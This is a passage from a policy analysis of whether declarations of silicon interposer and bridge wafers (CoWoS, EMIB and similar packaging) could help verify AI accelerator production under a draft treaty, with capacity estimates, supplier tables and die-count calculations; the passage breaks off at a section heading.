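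Huawei is the hardest case, and the most important one for an agreement that includes China. Its Ascend 910C joins two older 910B chips using what TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) calls "advanced packaging", a term that covers every packaging method discussed here. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES reports that Huawei has placed orders with SJ Semiconductor, whose packaging resembles CoWoS. According to TrendForce, a Huawei patent for an accelerator with four logic dies suggests it may use bridges instead of a conventional interposer. Companies often patent things they never make, but Huawei at least seems to be considering the same change as its competitors.

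| Designer | Accelerator | Package | Large silicon interposer? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100, H200 (Hopper) | CoWoS-S | Yes | Taipei Times |
| Nvidia | B200, B300 (Blackwell) | CoWoS-L | No | Tom's Hardware |
| AMD | MI350 series | CoWoS-S | Yes | ServeTheHome |
| AMD | MI455X | CoWoS-L | No | AMD |
| Google | TPU, seventh and eighth generations | CoWoS-L | No | Tom's Hardware |
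| Amazon | Trainium2, Trainium3 | CoWoS-R | No | Patel and colleagues (2025) |
| Meta | High-end accelerators, 2026 | CoWoS-L | No | DIGITIMES |
| Broadcom customers | Stacked-die accelerators | CoWoS, version unspecified | Unknown | TechPowerUp |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | Unspecified | Unknown | TrendForce |

### The share of CoWoS-L

In 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that CoWoS-L would make up 75 percent of TSMC's CoWoS by the fourth quarter of 2026. There seems to be no public measurement of the actual share, but the forecast is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* puts Nvidia at about 60 percent of world CoWoS demand in 2026, and Broadcom and AMD together at another 26 percent. If Nvidia has moved nearly all of its share to CoWoS-L, as Huang planned, the forecast requires only about 15 more percentage points from AMD, Google, Meta and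 all other customers. This check is rough because the 60 percent is a share of world demand, while the forecast covers only TSMC.

Early Blackwell packages reportedly warped because their parts expanded by different amounts when heated, and Nvidia lost some of its output before it fixed the problem. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 exposure fields with yields above 98 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. In September 2026 TrendForce expected CoWoS-L to remain the main package for AI chips until 2028 because it is mature and has good yields, according to *集邦咨询：预计至2028年CoWoS-L仍将是AI芯片主流封装方案* in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times).

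TSMC could still make many silicon interposers even if CoWoS-L took 75 percent of its CoWoS capacity. DIGITIMES expected that capacity to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would leave about 22,000 for CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R together. That is more than TSMC's capacity for all kinds of CoWoS at the end of 2023. The number of interposer wafers could therefore have stayed roughly level over those three years while accelerator production grew several times over, and inspectors who counted only interposer wafers might have missed that growth.

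### Packages after CoWoS-L

TSMC's plans make a return to large interposers unlikely. The company intends to offer packages of 9.5 exposure fields in 2027, 14 in 2028 and more than 14 in 2029, when the largest would hold 24 HBM stacks. Fourteen fields is about 12,000 mm², more than four times the limit of CoWoS-S. Designers who want packages of that size will use bridges, or possibly polymer wiring, rather than one continuous piece of silicon.

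Intel's competing method, EMIB-T (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), sets silicon bridges directly into the package substrate. It needs no moulded interposer, so there is no CoWoS wafer to count, and the bridges are the only interposer-like silicon in the package. The "T" refers to TSVs, which carry power straight up through the bridge and, by Intel's figures, cut the loss of supply voltage by 68 to 80 percent. TrendForce reports that EMIB-T already supports packages of more than six exposure fields and that Intel aims for more than twelve by 2028.

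Google reportedly plans to use EMIB-T for a TPU code-named Humufish, and to have Intel package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Counterpoint Research expects combined shipments of Humufish and the TPU 8t to approach 5 million that year if Intel's yields are good enough (*MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments*). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo also treats yield as an unsolved problem, and as Google's responsibility (*Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*). If the plan succeeds, a declaration that covered only TSMC would miss millions of accelerators a year.

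TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round carrier wafer with a square panel to lower costs and increase output, according to *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026). GMT8 Press puts mass production in 2028, but it is a weak source and TSMC could easily change the date. Panels would make the CoWoS wafer obsolete as a unit of capacity, but they would not by themselves change the count of bridges, because factories would still make any bridges inside the panels on round silicon wafers.

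Glass could matter more, depending on where manufacturers put it. TSMC is reportedly working with the Japanese substrate maker Ibiden and the Taiwanese panel maker Innolux on glass substrates (Chen, 2026, *TSMC reportedly teams with Ibiden, Innolux to push CoPoS, glass substrates*). A glass substrate replaces the board beneath the interposer but not the silicon above it. If manufacturers instead ran the fine wiring between chips through glass, the package might contain no silicon interposer or bridge, much like Trainium.

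### What a declaration should count

The simplest definition would cover only large interposers, for example continuous pieces of silicon larger than one exposure field. Inspectors could recognise them fairly easily, and each package has exactly one. The definition would also cover important accelerators, because even H100s could be used to exceed the draft treaty's training limit, and a state that could make only H100-class packages might well rely on CoWoS-S.

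But a limit on large interposers would be very easy to satisfy without making fewer accelerators. A company could redesign its product for CoWoS-L, as Nvidia and AMD have already done for commercial reasons, and it would then have no large interposers to declare. The limit would also give every designer another reason to make a change that most were already making. A declaration would therefore have to include bridges.

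Extending the definition to cover bridges takes more than removing the minimum area. A definition that required copper vias would leave out Intel's earlier EMIB bridges, which have none. One that excluded parts with transistors would also become outdated. Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel plans bridges with active circuits and built-in voltage regulators, and that TSMC is further along with both. Patel and colleagues (2025) already refer to an "Active Interposer Die" in AMD's MI450X, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process.

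Defining these parts by what they do would be better. A declaration could cover any piece of silicon whose main purpose is to carry signals between chips in the same package, whatever its area and whether or not it has vias or transistors. It would need to exempt dies that the parties already count as logic chips, to avoid counting them twice.

A test package from Marvell shows a dispute that would remain. Its organic interposer contains six photonic dies, six electrical bridges and twelve capacitor dies. The bridges would clearly count and the capacitors would not, but the parties would have to decide whether the photonic dies, which convert signals between electricity and light, serve a different purpose.

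The wider definition would give a more complete total than a count of large interposers, but the total would be less specific to AI because ordinary processors use bridges too. Intel's Granite Rapids server processors have them, and TrendForce reports that AMD will use CoWoS-L for some of its next server processors, code-named Venice. Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027, as Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. TSMC can also use the same bridge design in several products, so a factory may not know when it starts a wafer whether the bridges will end up in accelerators.

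Factories should therefore declare large interposers and bridges separately, with the dimensions of each design. A combined total would be nearly meaningless, because one wafer of bridges can supply many more packages than one wafer of large interposers. Separate declarations would still miss Trainium3, whose chips are connected through copper and polymer, unless the parties also counted organic interposers or finished packages.

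## Who makes interposers, and how many?

Three Taiwanese foundries, TSMC, UMC and Powerchip, reportedly make silicon interposers or bridges today, and SMIC reportedly makes interposers in China. A fab in Singapore is scheduled to start making them in 2027, and one in New York in 2028. The second claim in the chain, that few foundries make interposers, therefore holds for now. There are hardly any public figures for how many interposer wafers each company starts.

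### TSMC and UMC

TSMC makes interposers for its own packaging lines. *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus* (Liang and Yeh, 2024) described TSMC as the only company able to carry out the whole CoWoS process, from the logic wafer and the interposer to the finished package. Analysts estimate TSMC's output in CoWoS wafers, a unit that includes packages with no silicon interposer.

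UMC, unusually, has given a capacity figure for interposers alone. In August 2023 it said it could make 3,000 wafers a month and planned to double that at its Singapore plant within six to nine months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Establishes Non-TSMC CoWoS Supply Chain, UMC Doubles Interposer Capacity* (2023). Industry sources expected UMC to eventually reach 10,000 a month, which might have matched TSMC's capacity, but UMC said only that it was evaluating its options.

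UMC has probably not reached 10,000 interposer wafers a month. In late 2025 UMC (2025) told investors that its interposers were in production for small chips, that it expected larger volumes for AI and other uses in 2026 and 2027, and that it had no plan to expand capacity. *Q2 2026 United Microelectronics Corp Earnings Call* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of NT$68.7 billion on 1.13 million wafers, or roughly US$2,000 a wafer. At that price, 10,000 interposer wafers a month would bring in about $240 million a year, which is most of the roughly $300 million UMC expects in 2026 from all its AI-related products, including power-management chips and photonics. This check is rough, because interposers may sell for less than the average wafer and a line can run below its capacity.

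UMC's newer business is in bridges. On the same call, its chief executive, Jason Wang, said that bridges and separate trench capacitors were already in production, and that UMC had more than ten active customers for advanced packaging and over 35 new products under discussion. Intel is apparently one of those customers. TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Becomes Intel’s Exclusive EMIB Silicon Capacitor Supplier* (2026) reports that UMC makes the silicon bridges for Intel's EMIB packages at its 300 mm fabs in Taiwan and Singapore. Declarations about bridges collected only from packaging companies could therefore miss the fabs that make them.

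Wang also ruled out offering a complete CoWoS process, so UMC has to send its interposers and bridges to another company for packaging. This helps an inspector, because both companies would have records of the shipments. Finding the wafers inside UMC would be harder. UMC (2026) gives its total capacity as more than 400,000 wafers a month, so even 10,000 interposer wafers would be less than 2.5 percent of it. UMC is also constructing a building in Tainan to expand its advanced packaging, but has so far committed only to the shell.

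### New makers

The clearest example of a new maker is VSMC, a joint venture in Singapore between TSMC's affiliate Vanguard International Semiconductor and the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The original plan, according to NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024*, was to make 55,000 wafers a month by 2029, all for analogue, mixed-signal and power-management products using 130 to 40 nm processes. By May 2026 the partners had added silicon interposers and cut the planned capacity to 44,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Affiliate VIS Reportedly Weighs Second 12-Inch Fab Amid Tight Capacity* (2026). The cut suggests that an interposer wafer occupies the fab's equipment for longer than the wafers it replaces. The number of interposer wafers among the 44,000 is not public.

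TSMC is licensing the technology to VSMC and has helped it move in more than 200 machines, which are now running trial production. Volume production should begin in 2027. Chen (2026) reports in *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2* that customers have already booked the entire fab and that the partners have begun a preliminary evaluation of a second one. The first fab originally had nothing to do with AI accelerators, but it became part of their supply chain in about two years, using mature processes.

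GlobalFoundries will be the next company to make interposers. In October 2026 the American foundry announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement to make them at its fab in Malta, New York, for TSMC, with volume production starting in the first half of 2028. According to the company's announcement, *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers* (Design & Reuse), this will be the first American source of interposers for advanced packaging. *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that the agreement includes an option to expand.

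The announcement gives no wafer count. Spread evenly over five years, $2 billion would buy about 17,000 wafers a month at UMC's average price, or half as many at twice that price. The real number could be well outside this range, because the money may also pay for new equipment and production will not start until 2028.

It is also uncertain what kind of interposer GlobalFoundries will make. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* says they are for CoWoS-S, but the announcement mentions only CoWoS and "multiple product generations". If Tom's Hardware is right, TSMC expects to need large interposers into the 2030s, even though most new accelerators have moved to bridges. Counting large interposers would then stay useful for longer than that move suggests.

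According to TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Secures Intel EMIB Certification for Silicon Capacitors* (2026), Powerchip already supplies interposers for both CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L and is gaining orders that TSMC cannot handle. (In CoWoS-L, the silicon parts would presumably be bridges.) The report also gives a target of more than 10,000 wafers a month by 2027, but for capacitors rather than interposers. DIGITIMES reported that Powerchip opened its Tongluo fab in November 2024 with equipment for making interposers. Powerchip has since sold the fab to the memory maker Micron, so an inspector using a two-year-old list of interposer sites might contact the wrong company about Tongluo.

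There is less evidence about Samsung. Liang and Yeh wrote in 2024 that it planned to compete with CoWoS using its own packages, I-Cube and H-Cube, but that customers had not yet validated them. Samsung also makes HBM and runs a foundry, so if its packages sell, it could make nearly everything in an accelerator itself. No other company would then have a record of buying the interposers.

### What packaging houses do

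Packaging houses such as ASE and Amkor buy interposers and bridges from foundries. These packaging houses matter to a count because they are taking over more of the work of attaching chips to the interposer (the chip-on-wafer stage) and mounting the result on a substrate (the wafer-on-substrate stage).

TSMC used to keep the chip-on-wafer stage, which is harder and more profitable, and gave much of the wafer-on-substrate stage to packaging houses. It later had to outsource some chip-on-wafer work too, and TrendForce reported that it chose a plant owned by SPIL, an ASE subsidiary. In August 2026 the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that TSMC would greatly expand its chip-on-wafer outsourcing, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). The packaging houses were ordering machines to cut up wafers and bond chips. They will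 probably keep buying interposers, because neither kind of machine makes them.

A second arrangement leaves TSMC out of packaging. ASE and SPIL are building their own chip-on-wafer lines, with backing from customers such as AMD. The chip designer would have TSMC make the logic wafers and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do all the packaging. The interposers might come from UMC or another foundry, in which case TSMC would have no record of them.

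Packaging houses that will need silicon bridges are investing heavily. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* puts ASE's capital spending for 2026 at $10.5 billion, nearly twice the previous year's. SPIL has started building a plant in Douliu, Taiwan, that will do CoWoS packaging from 2028, and is developing a bridge-based package with AMD, according to TrendForce's *ASE’s SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). Powertech, also Taiwanese, plans to mass-produce AI packages with silicon bridges on square panels from about mid-2027, TrendForce reports.

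### China

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes most of the country's advanced logic chips and interposers, according to Liang and Yeh, who cite the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. It then sends them to packaging houses such as Tongfu and JCET for the wafer-on-substrate stage. Liang and Yeh call China's interposer capacity "sufficient" but don't give a figure in wafers. Their judgement dates from 2024, when Chinese designers with access to TSMC still preferred it to SMIC.

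SJ Semiconductor appears to have become more important since. The DIGITIMES analyst Tony Huang, cited in Chen's *Advanced packaging emerges as AI's next performance frontier*, names SMIC as China's main foundry for data-centre AI chips and SJ Semiconductor as the country's main company for CoWoS-type packaging. leonliao's *Inside China’s Advanced Packaging Rush* relays Chinese reports that SJ Semiconductor has one of the more mature platforms of this kind in mainland China. It is unclear from either account whether SJ Semiconductor buys its interposers or makes some of them. The usual division between foundries and packaging houses may therefore not reliably show where China's interposers come from.

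Estimates of China's capacity are very weak. leonliao's essay lists interposer capacity among China's remaining gaps, but it is a general survey with no wafer figures. Huang says China wants to supply over 70 percent of its own data-centre AI chips, and he expects Chinese chips to make up more than 15 percent of world shipments by 2030. Those figures are for finished chips. Converting them to interposers would require knowing how each chip is packaged, which is still unclear for Huawei's Ascend line. Tongfu's total output would also be a poor measure of how many Chinese accelerators are made, because it packages chips for AMD, partly in Malaysia.

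The table lists the reported makers of interposers and bridges. A dash means that there is no figure in the source.

| Maker | Site | Product | Reported volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Interposers and bridges for its own packages | — | Liang and Yeh |
| UMC | Taiwan, Singapore | Interposers; bridges for Intel | 3,000 interposer wafers a month in 2023, with 6,000 planned | TrendForce |
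| Powerchip | Taiwan | Interposers for CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L | — | TrendForce |
| VSMC | Singapore | Interposers, from 2027 | Part of a planned 44,000 wafers a month | TrendForce |
| GlobalFoundries | Malta, New York | Interposers for TSMC, from 2028 | — | Design & Reuse |
| SMIC | China | Interposers | — | Liang and Yeh |
| Samsung | — | CoWoS-like packages, planned in 2024 | — | Liang and Yeh |

### How good are the CoWoS estimates?

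Because there are so few figures for interposers, analysts usually use CoWoS capacity instead. In June 2026, institutional investors estimated that TSMC would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month that year and that packaging houses would add 50,000 to 60,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Together that would be nearly 200,000, but the sum may count some wafers twice. If a packaging house does only the wafer-on-substrate stage, the same package has already used TSMC's chip-on-wafer capacity.

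Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity have a mixed record. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported in December 2024 that investors expected 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 90,000 by the end of 2026. The 2025 figure agrees well with later estimates, but the 2026 figure now looks about a third too low, as does DIGITIMES's forecast of 88,000 for the same date. The shortfall of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month is larger than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity in 2024 (35,000, according to the December forecast).

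Estimates for 2027 have also risen quickly. In July 2026, Chen attributed a figure of at least 200,000 wafers to "market chatter" (*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). The forecast for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, so it deserves less weight than the others.

| Published | End of 2026 | Later | Source |
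|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90,000 | — | TrendForce |
| April 2026 | 115,000–140,000 | about 170,000 in 2027 | TrendForce |
| July 2026 | — | at least 200,000 in 2027 | Chen |
| August 2026 | 140,000 | 220,000 by the end of 2027 | TrendForce |
| September 2026 | 130,000 | 260,000 by 2028 | AsiaAI.FYI |

All of these numbers are estimates from investors, equipment suppliers and unnamed people in the supply chain. They often reach readers through the same few Taiwanese newspapers, so two reports may agree only because they share a source. The reports also count wafers differently. Asia Business Daily counted wafers entering the line and gave a figure of 90,000 to 120,000 a month for TSMC, published in the same month as the estimate of 140,000 for the end of the year.

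TSMC's public guidance provides a rough check on the capacity forecasts. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to a factor of at least 19. If capacity reaches 220,000 wafers a month in 2027, it was at most about 11,600 in 2022, which is consistent with the 13,000 to 16,000 estimated for the end of 2023. But a 2027 figure of 170,000 would fit almost as well, so the check supports the general scale of the forecasts without showing which one is right.

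### Why CoWoS wafers are not interposer wafers

Even an exact figure for CoWoS capacity would not be enough to determine the number of silicon interposer wafers, because the two match only for CoWoS-S. A CoWoS-L wafer is a resin disc containing silicon bridges cut from other wafers, and CoWoS-R uses no silicon interposer wafer.

Suppose that TSMC can process 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026 and that CoWoS-L makes up 75 percent of them, as DIGITIMES forecast. That leaves 35,000 for CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R combined, so TSMC could be using at most 35,000 wafers of large interposers a month. (The older total of 88,000 would leave 22,000.) The other 105,000 wafers need only bridges. TSMC's test package had more than ten bridges in an interposer of about 2,500 mm². Ten bridges of 54 mm² each, the size of the Intel bridge described earlier, would fill about 22 percent of that interposer.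 One bridge wafer would then supply between four and five CoWoS-L wafers, and TSMC would need about 23,000 bridge wafers a month.

On these assumptions, 140,000 CoWoS wafers contain at most about 58,000 wafers' worth of interposers and bridges. The bridge size is a guess and the calculation ignores scrap, but only very large bridges would bring the two totals close together. The ratio also depends on TSMC's mix of packages, so no fixed factor would convert one total into the other.

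The figures also differ in what they count. Capacity is the number of wafers a line could process in a month, while wafer starts are wafers a foundry has begun processing. A foundry starts an interposer wafer well before the packaging line needs it, and some wafers wait in stock or end up as scrap. The interposer may also come from another company. Once GlobalFoundries is supplying TSMC, the same interposer wafer will appear in both GlobalFoundries' wafer starts and TSMC's CoWoS total, so adding the two would count it twice. Some chip-on-wafer capacity doesn't serve accelerators. DIGITIMES expects Apple's A20 phone processor to use a different package that adds to demand for chip-on-wafer capacity.

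### Which governments could require declarations

The number of makers will probably keep growing. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, sees interposers and trench capacitors as a large new market for mature fabs, and most recent entrants already had the basic processes when orders came. But four governments could together require declarations from every maker in the table except Samsung. Taiwan could require them from TSMC, Powerchip and UMC's Taiwanese fabs, Singapore from VSMC and UMC's fab there, China from SMIC, and the United States from GlobalFoundries starting in 2028. Covering Samsung would also take South Korea.

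Taiwan matters most because most of this work happens there. Huang estimates that Taiwanese companies had about 77 percent of the market for packaging data-centre AI chips in 2024, or 90 percent without HBM assembly, and expects the first figure to be close to 70 percent in 2030. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as its territory. The United States and China, the first members of the draft treaty's council, do not govern Taiwan, so the parties would need an arrangement that let Taiwan's government submit declarations without settling the island's status.

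TSMC's central position makes some of the new makers easier to check. GlobalFoundries will sell its interposers to TSMC, so its shipments should match TSMC's purchases, and the two companies' records would be under different governments. VSMC, which depends on TSMC for its licence and some of its equipment, may well sell to TSMC too. UMC has customers outside Taiwan and Singapore, above all Intel, whose purchase records could be compared with its sales. SMIC is harder to check because its interposers go to Chinese packaging houses, so one government would usually control both the buyer's and the seller's records, and there is no earlier estimate of volume to compare them with.

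## How many accelerators does an interposer wafer stand for?

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 20 silicon interposers of 2,500 mm², each of which can go into one accelerator. If the foundry makes silicon bridges instead, the same wafer might supply 60 accelerators, or more than 100. A declaration of 10,000 wafers could therefore mean anywhere from about 200,000 to over a million accelerators. The foundry can narrow this range greatly by declaring which products the wafers are for. Even then the figure is a maximum, because each accelerator also needs logic dies and memory.

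### How many interposers fit on a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², or 28 times 2,500 mm². Fewer than 28 interposers fit, because they are rectangles and the wafer is round, and a piece that overhangs the edge is worthless. Chipmakers estimate the number of whole pieces, or gross die count, with this formula:

*N* = π*d*²/(4*S*) − π*d*/√(2*S*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one piece. The first term is the wafer's area divided by *S*. The second is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square piece, which gives a rough number of incomplete pieces at the edge. For interposers of 2,500 mm², the terms are 28.3 and 13.3, so about 15 fit. The share lost at the edge rises from about 9 percent for pieces of 100 mm² to 47 percent for pieces of 2,500 mm², which helps explain why Hu and colleagues warn that the gross die count falls steeply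 beyond three exposure fields.

The correction is large enough that the formula needs checking. Its accuracy depends on the size and shape of the die, and *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) gives coefficients that bring several versions closer to the exact count. When only a few large interposers fit on a wafer, it is simpler to draw a grid on the wafer and count the whole rectangles. The last column of the table gives these counts, assuming an unusable margin of 3 mm around the edge, as Epoch AI does for logic wafers.

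| Interposer area | Shape | Formula | Whole pieces on a centred grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 mm² | 25.5 × 32.5 mm | 62 | 64 |
| 1,700 mm² | 33 × 52 mm | 25 | 28 |
| 2,500 mm² | 43 × 58 mm | 15 | 20 |
| 2,700 mm² | 52 × 52 mm | 13 | 16 |

The first shape is TSMC's usable exposure field, and the third is the interposer in Hu and colleagues' test package. The other two are assumptions. The formula works well for an interposer the size of one field, but gives a count that is a quarter too low for one the size of three. If a treaty used it to convert a limit on accelerators into a limit on wafers, a foundry could make a third more accelerators than the parties intended. Inspectors can avoid the problem by reading the number of complete interposers from the lithography tool's exposure program.

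### From interposers to working accelerators

Some interposers have defects, some packages fail during assembly, and some interposers go into test runs, samples or spare stock. The number of accelerators from *W* wafers is then

*A* = *W* × *N* × *Y*ᵢ × *Y*ₐ × (1 − *s*)

where *Y*ᵢ is the share of interposers that work, *Y*ₐ is the share of assembled packages that work, and *s* is the share of good interposers that never go into a product.

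There seems to be no public figure for *Y*ᵢ, but assembly yield is better documented. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of CoWoS-S packages work, and TSMC's newest large packages reach 99 percent for some customers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). These figures may already include bad interposers, in which case using both yields would count some losses twice.

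Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 wafers of 2,500 mm² interposers. If 86 percent of the interposers work (as in the earlier yield example), 5 percent of the good ones go to tests and stock, and 98 percent of the packages work, the foundry's wafers yield about 16,000 accelerators. They would yield 20,000 if every interposer ended up in a working accelerator. A less experienced packaging line would lose more. With the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's accelerators, the total would be about 13,000.

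To find the largest number of accelerators a declaration could represent, an inspector should ignore all these losses and use 20,000. Yields usually improve with practice, and the company that reports them may have reason to understate them.

Dividing the accelerators the industry ships by the wafers it uses gives lower numbers. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, or about nine per wafer. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of 377,000 wafers and 4.5 million accelerators sold give about twelve. These ratios understate what a wafer can hold because Nvidia uses some wafers for other products and some of the accelerators made from a year's wafers stay in stock. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the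 end of 2025. Including them would raise the 2025 ratio to nearly fourteen.

Delays also distort the ratio. The foundry has to finish the interposer before the eight weeks of packaging and testing begin. If production grows by 80 percent a year and three months pass between the interposer wafer's start and the accelerator's sale, this month's wafer starts will be 16 percent higher than the number needed for the accelerators sold this month. With an eight-month delay, they would be 48 percent higher. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months between the start of a logic wafer at SMIC and a finished Huawei Ascend, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The delay might be shorter for an interposer than for a logic die, since the packaging line needs the interposer later. Either way, inspectors would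 have to compare wafer starts with accelerators shipped some months later.

### How many packages a wafer of bridges supplies

The same calculation for CoWoS-L requires the size of each bridge and the number of bridges per package. Neither figure seems to be public for any current accelerator. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a disassembled B200, in which bridges join two logic dies, each nearly the size of one exposure field, and eight HBM stacks. Its public summary gives no bridge dimensions.

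The test packages that Hou and colleagues built had one bridge for each logic die or memory stack. At that ratio, a B200 would have ten. If each bridge measures 100 mm², the formula gives about 640 bridges per wafer, enough for 64 packages. The number of bridges per package and their size are both assumptions, and the table shows how much the result depends on them. The table's smallest bridge size, 54 mm², is that of a bridge Intel used to join two large dies, and its figure of 18 bridges per package comes from Hou and colleagues' larger package.

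| Area of one bridge | Bridges per wafer | Packages with 10 bridges | Packages with 18 bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 mm² | about 1,220 | about 120 | about 68 |
| 100 mm² | about 640 | 64 | about 36 |
| 200 mm² | about 310 | about 31 | about 17 |

The 18-bridge package also holds more logic and memory than a B200, so its lower numbers do not mean less computing power per wafer.

Geometry sets a minimum for the conversion. The bridges in a package cannot cover more area than the interposer that holds them, so a wafer of bridges will supply at least roughly as many packages as a wafer of continuous interposers of that size. There is no similar maximum. Epoch AI's standard memory stack is 11 mm on a side. A bridge of that length and 3 mm wide, the width of Intel's, would cover only 33 mm². A wafer would hold about 2,000 of them, enough for 200 packages. TSMC's bridges are probably larger because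 many contain capacitors, which take up area.

Defects hardly reduce the number of usable bridges. The defect rate that spoils 14 percent of three-field interposers would spoil less than 1 percent of 100 mm² bridges.

The earlier estimate that TSMC would need about 23,000 bridge wafers a month came from comparing areas alone. Counting whole pieces, with the same 54 mm² bridges, lowers it to about 17,000, because small bridges leave less of their wafer unused than large packages do.

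### What a declared product mix adds

If a foundry declared only that it had started 10,000 wafers of interposers and bridges, the possible totals would differ by a factor of more than seven:

- 160,000 accelerators if every wafer carried interposers of 2,700 mm²
- 200,000 if every wafer carried interposers of 2,500 mm²
- 640,000 if every wafer carried 100 mm² bridges, ten to a package
- 1.2 million if every wafer carried 54 mm² bridges, ten to a package

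Suppose the foundry adds that 4,000 of the wafers carry interposers of 2,500 mm² and the other 6,000 carry bridges of 100 mm². The interposers are enough for 80,000 accelerators. The bridges are enough for 384,000 if each package has ten and 213,000 if each has 18. The total is then between 293,000 and 464,000, so the highest estimate is 1.6 times the lowest instead of seven times. If the foundry's customers also declare how many bridges each product contains, the parties can calculate a single maximum. The remaining uncertainty then comes mostly from yield, stock and bridges for products other than accelerators.

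The split between interposers and bridges deserves more checking than the total. In this example, a foundry that secretly moved 1,000 wafers from interposers to bridges could supply another 44,000 accelerators without changing its total wafer starts. To hide that many accelerators by underreporting interposer wafers, it would have to leave out 2,200 wafers, more than half the number declared.

A foundry can report the area of a bridge from its own design files, but it may not know how many its customer puts in a package. UMC, for example, sells bridges to Intel, which does the packaging, so Intel would have to report the number of bridges per package. If the same bridge goes into both accelerators and server processors, Intel would also have to declare how many went into each. Without that information, inspectors could still assume that every bridge went into an accelerator, but the resulting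 maximum number of accelerators might be too high to be useful.

### Why packages are a poor measure of computing power

Even an exact count of packages would be a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei's 1.5 million. Nvidia's would have about 26 times as much computing power in total, equivalent to 23 million H100s compared with 880,000 for Huawei's. Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 each have two main logic dies, but the B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic and the Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in die area, transistor density, power and design.

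The number of logic dies in a package is also growing. TSMC (2026) plans to produce a package in 2028 with about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. A limit of one million packages a year would give manufacturers a reason to build larger packages, because it would allow two million logic dies if all the packages resembled the B200 and about ten million if they resembled the one TSMC plans.

The number of continuous-interposer wafers is a steadier measure. A wafer holds 64 one-field interposers or 16 of the largest, but their combined area is between about 43,000 and 53,000 mm² for every size in the first table. The logic dies and memory have to fit on that area, so making packages bigger doesn't let a foundry support much more silicon per wafer. Better logic processes would still raise the computing power per wafer, and designers can change the balance between logic and memory. TSMC's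 N3P process, which Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators use, has about twice the transistor density of SMIC's best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI.

Bridge wafers lack this advantage because the area of a bridge depends on the connections between dies. Two logic dies can therefore become larger without needing a larger bridge between them.

The parties could instead convert each accelerator into H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does. It divides the accelerator's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 910C does not support that arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Other measures would rank accelerators differently. The two versions of the Ascend 950, for example, have the same logic dies, but one can move 4 terabytes a second to and from memory and the other only 1.6. Peak speed does not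 capture that difference, which matters for some AI work. The parties would have to agree on a formula and on a way to test new accelerators, and counting interposers would not provide either.

### Comparing interposers, logic dies and memory

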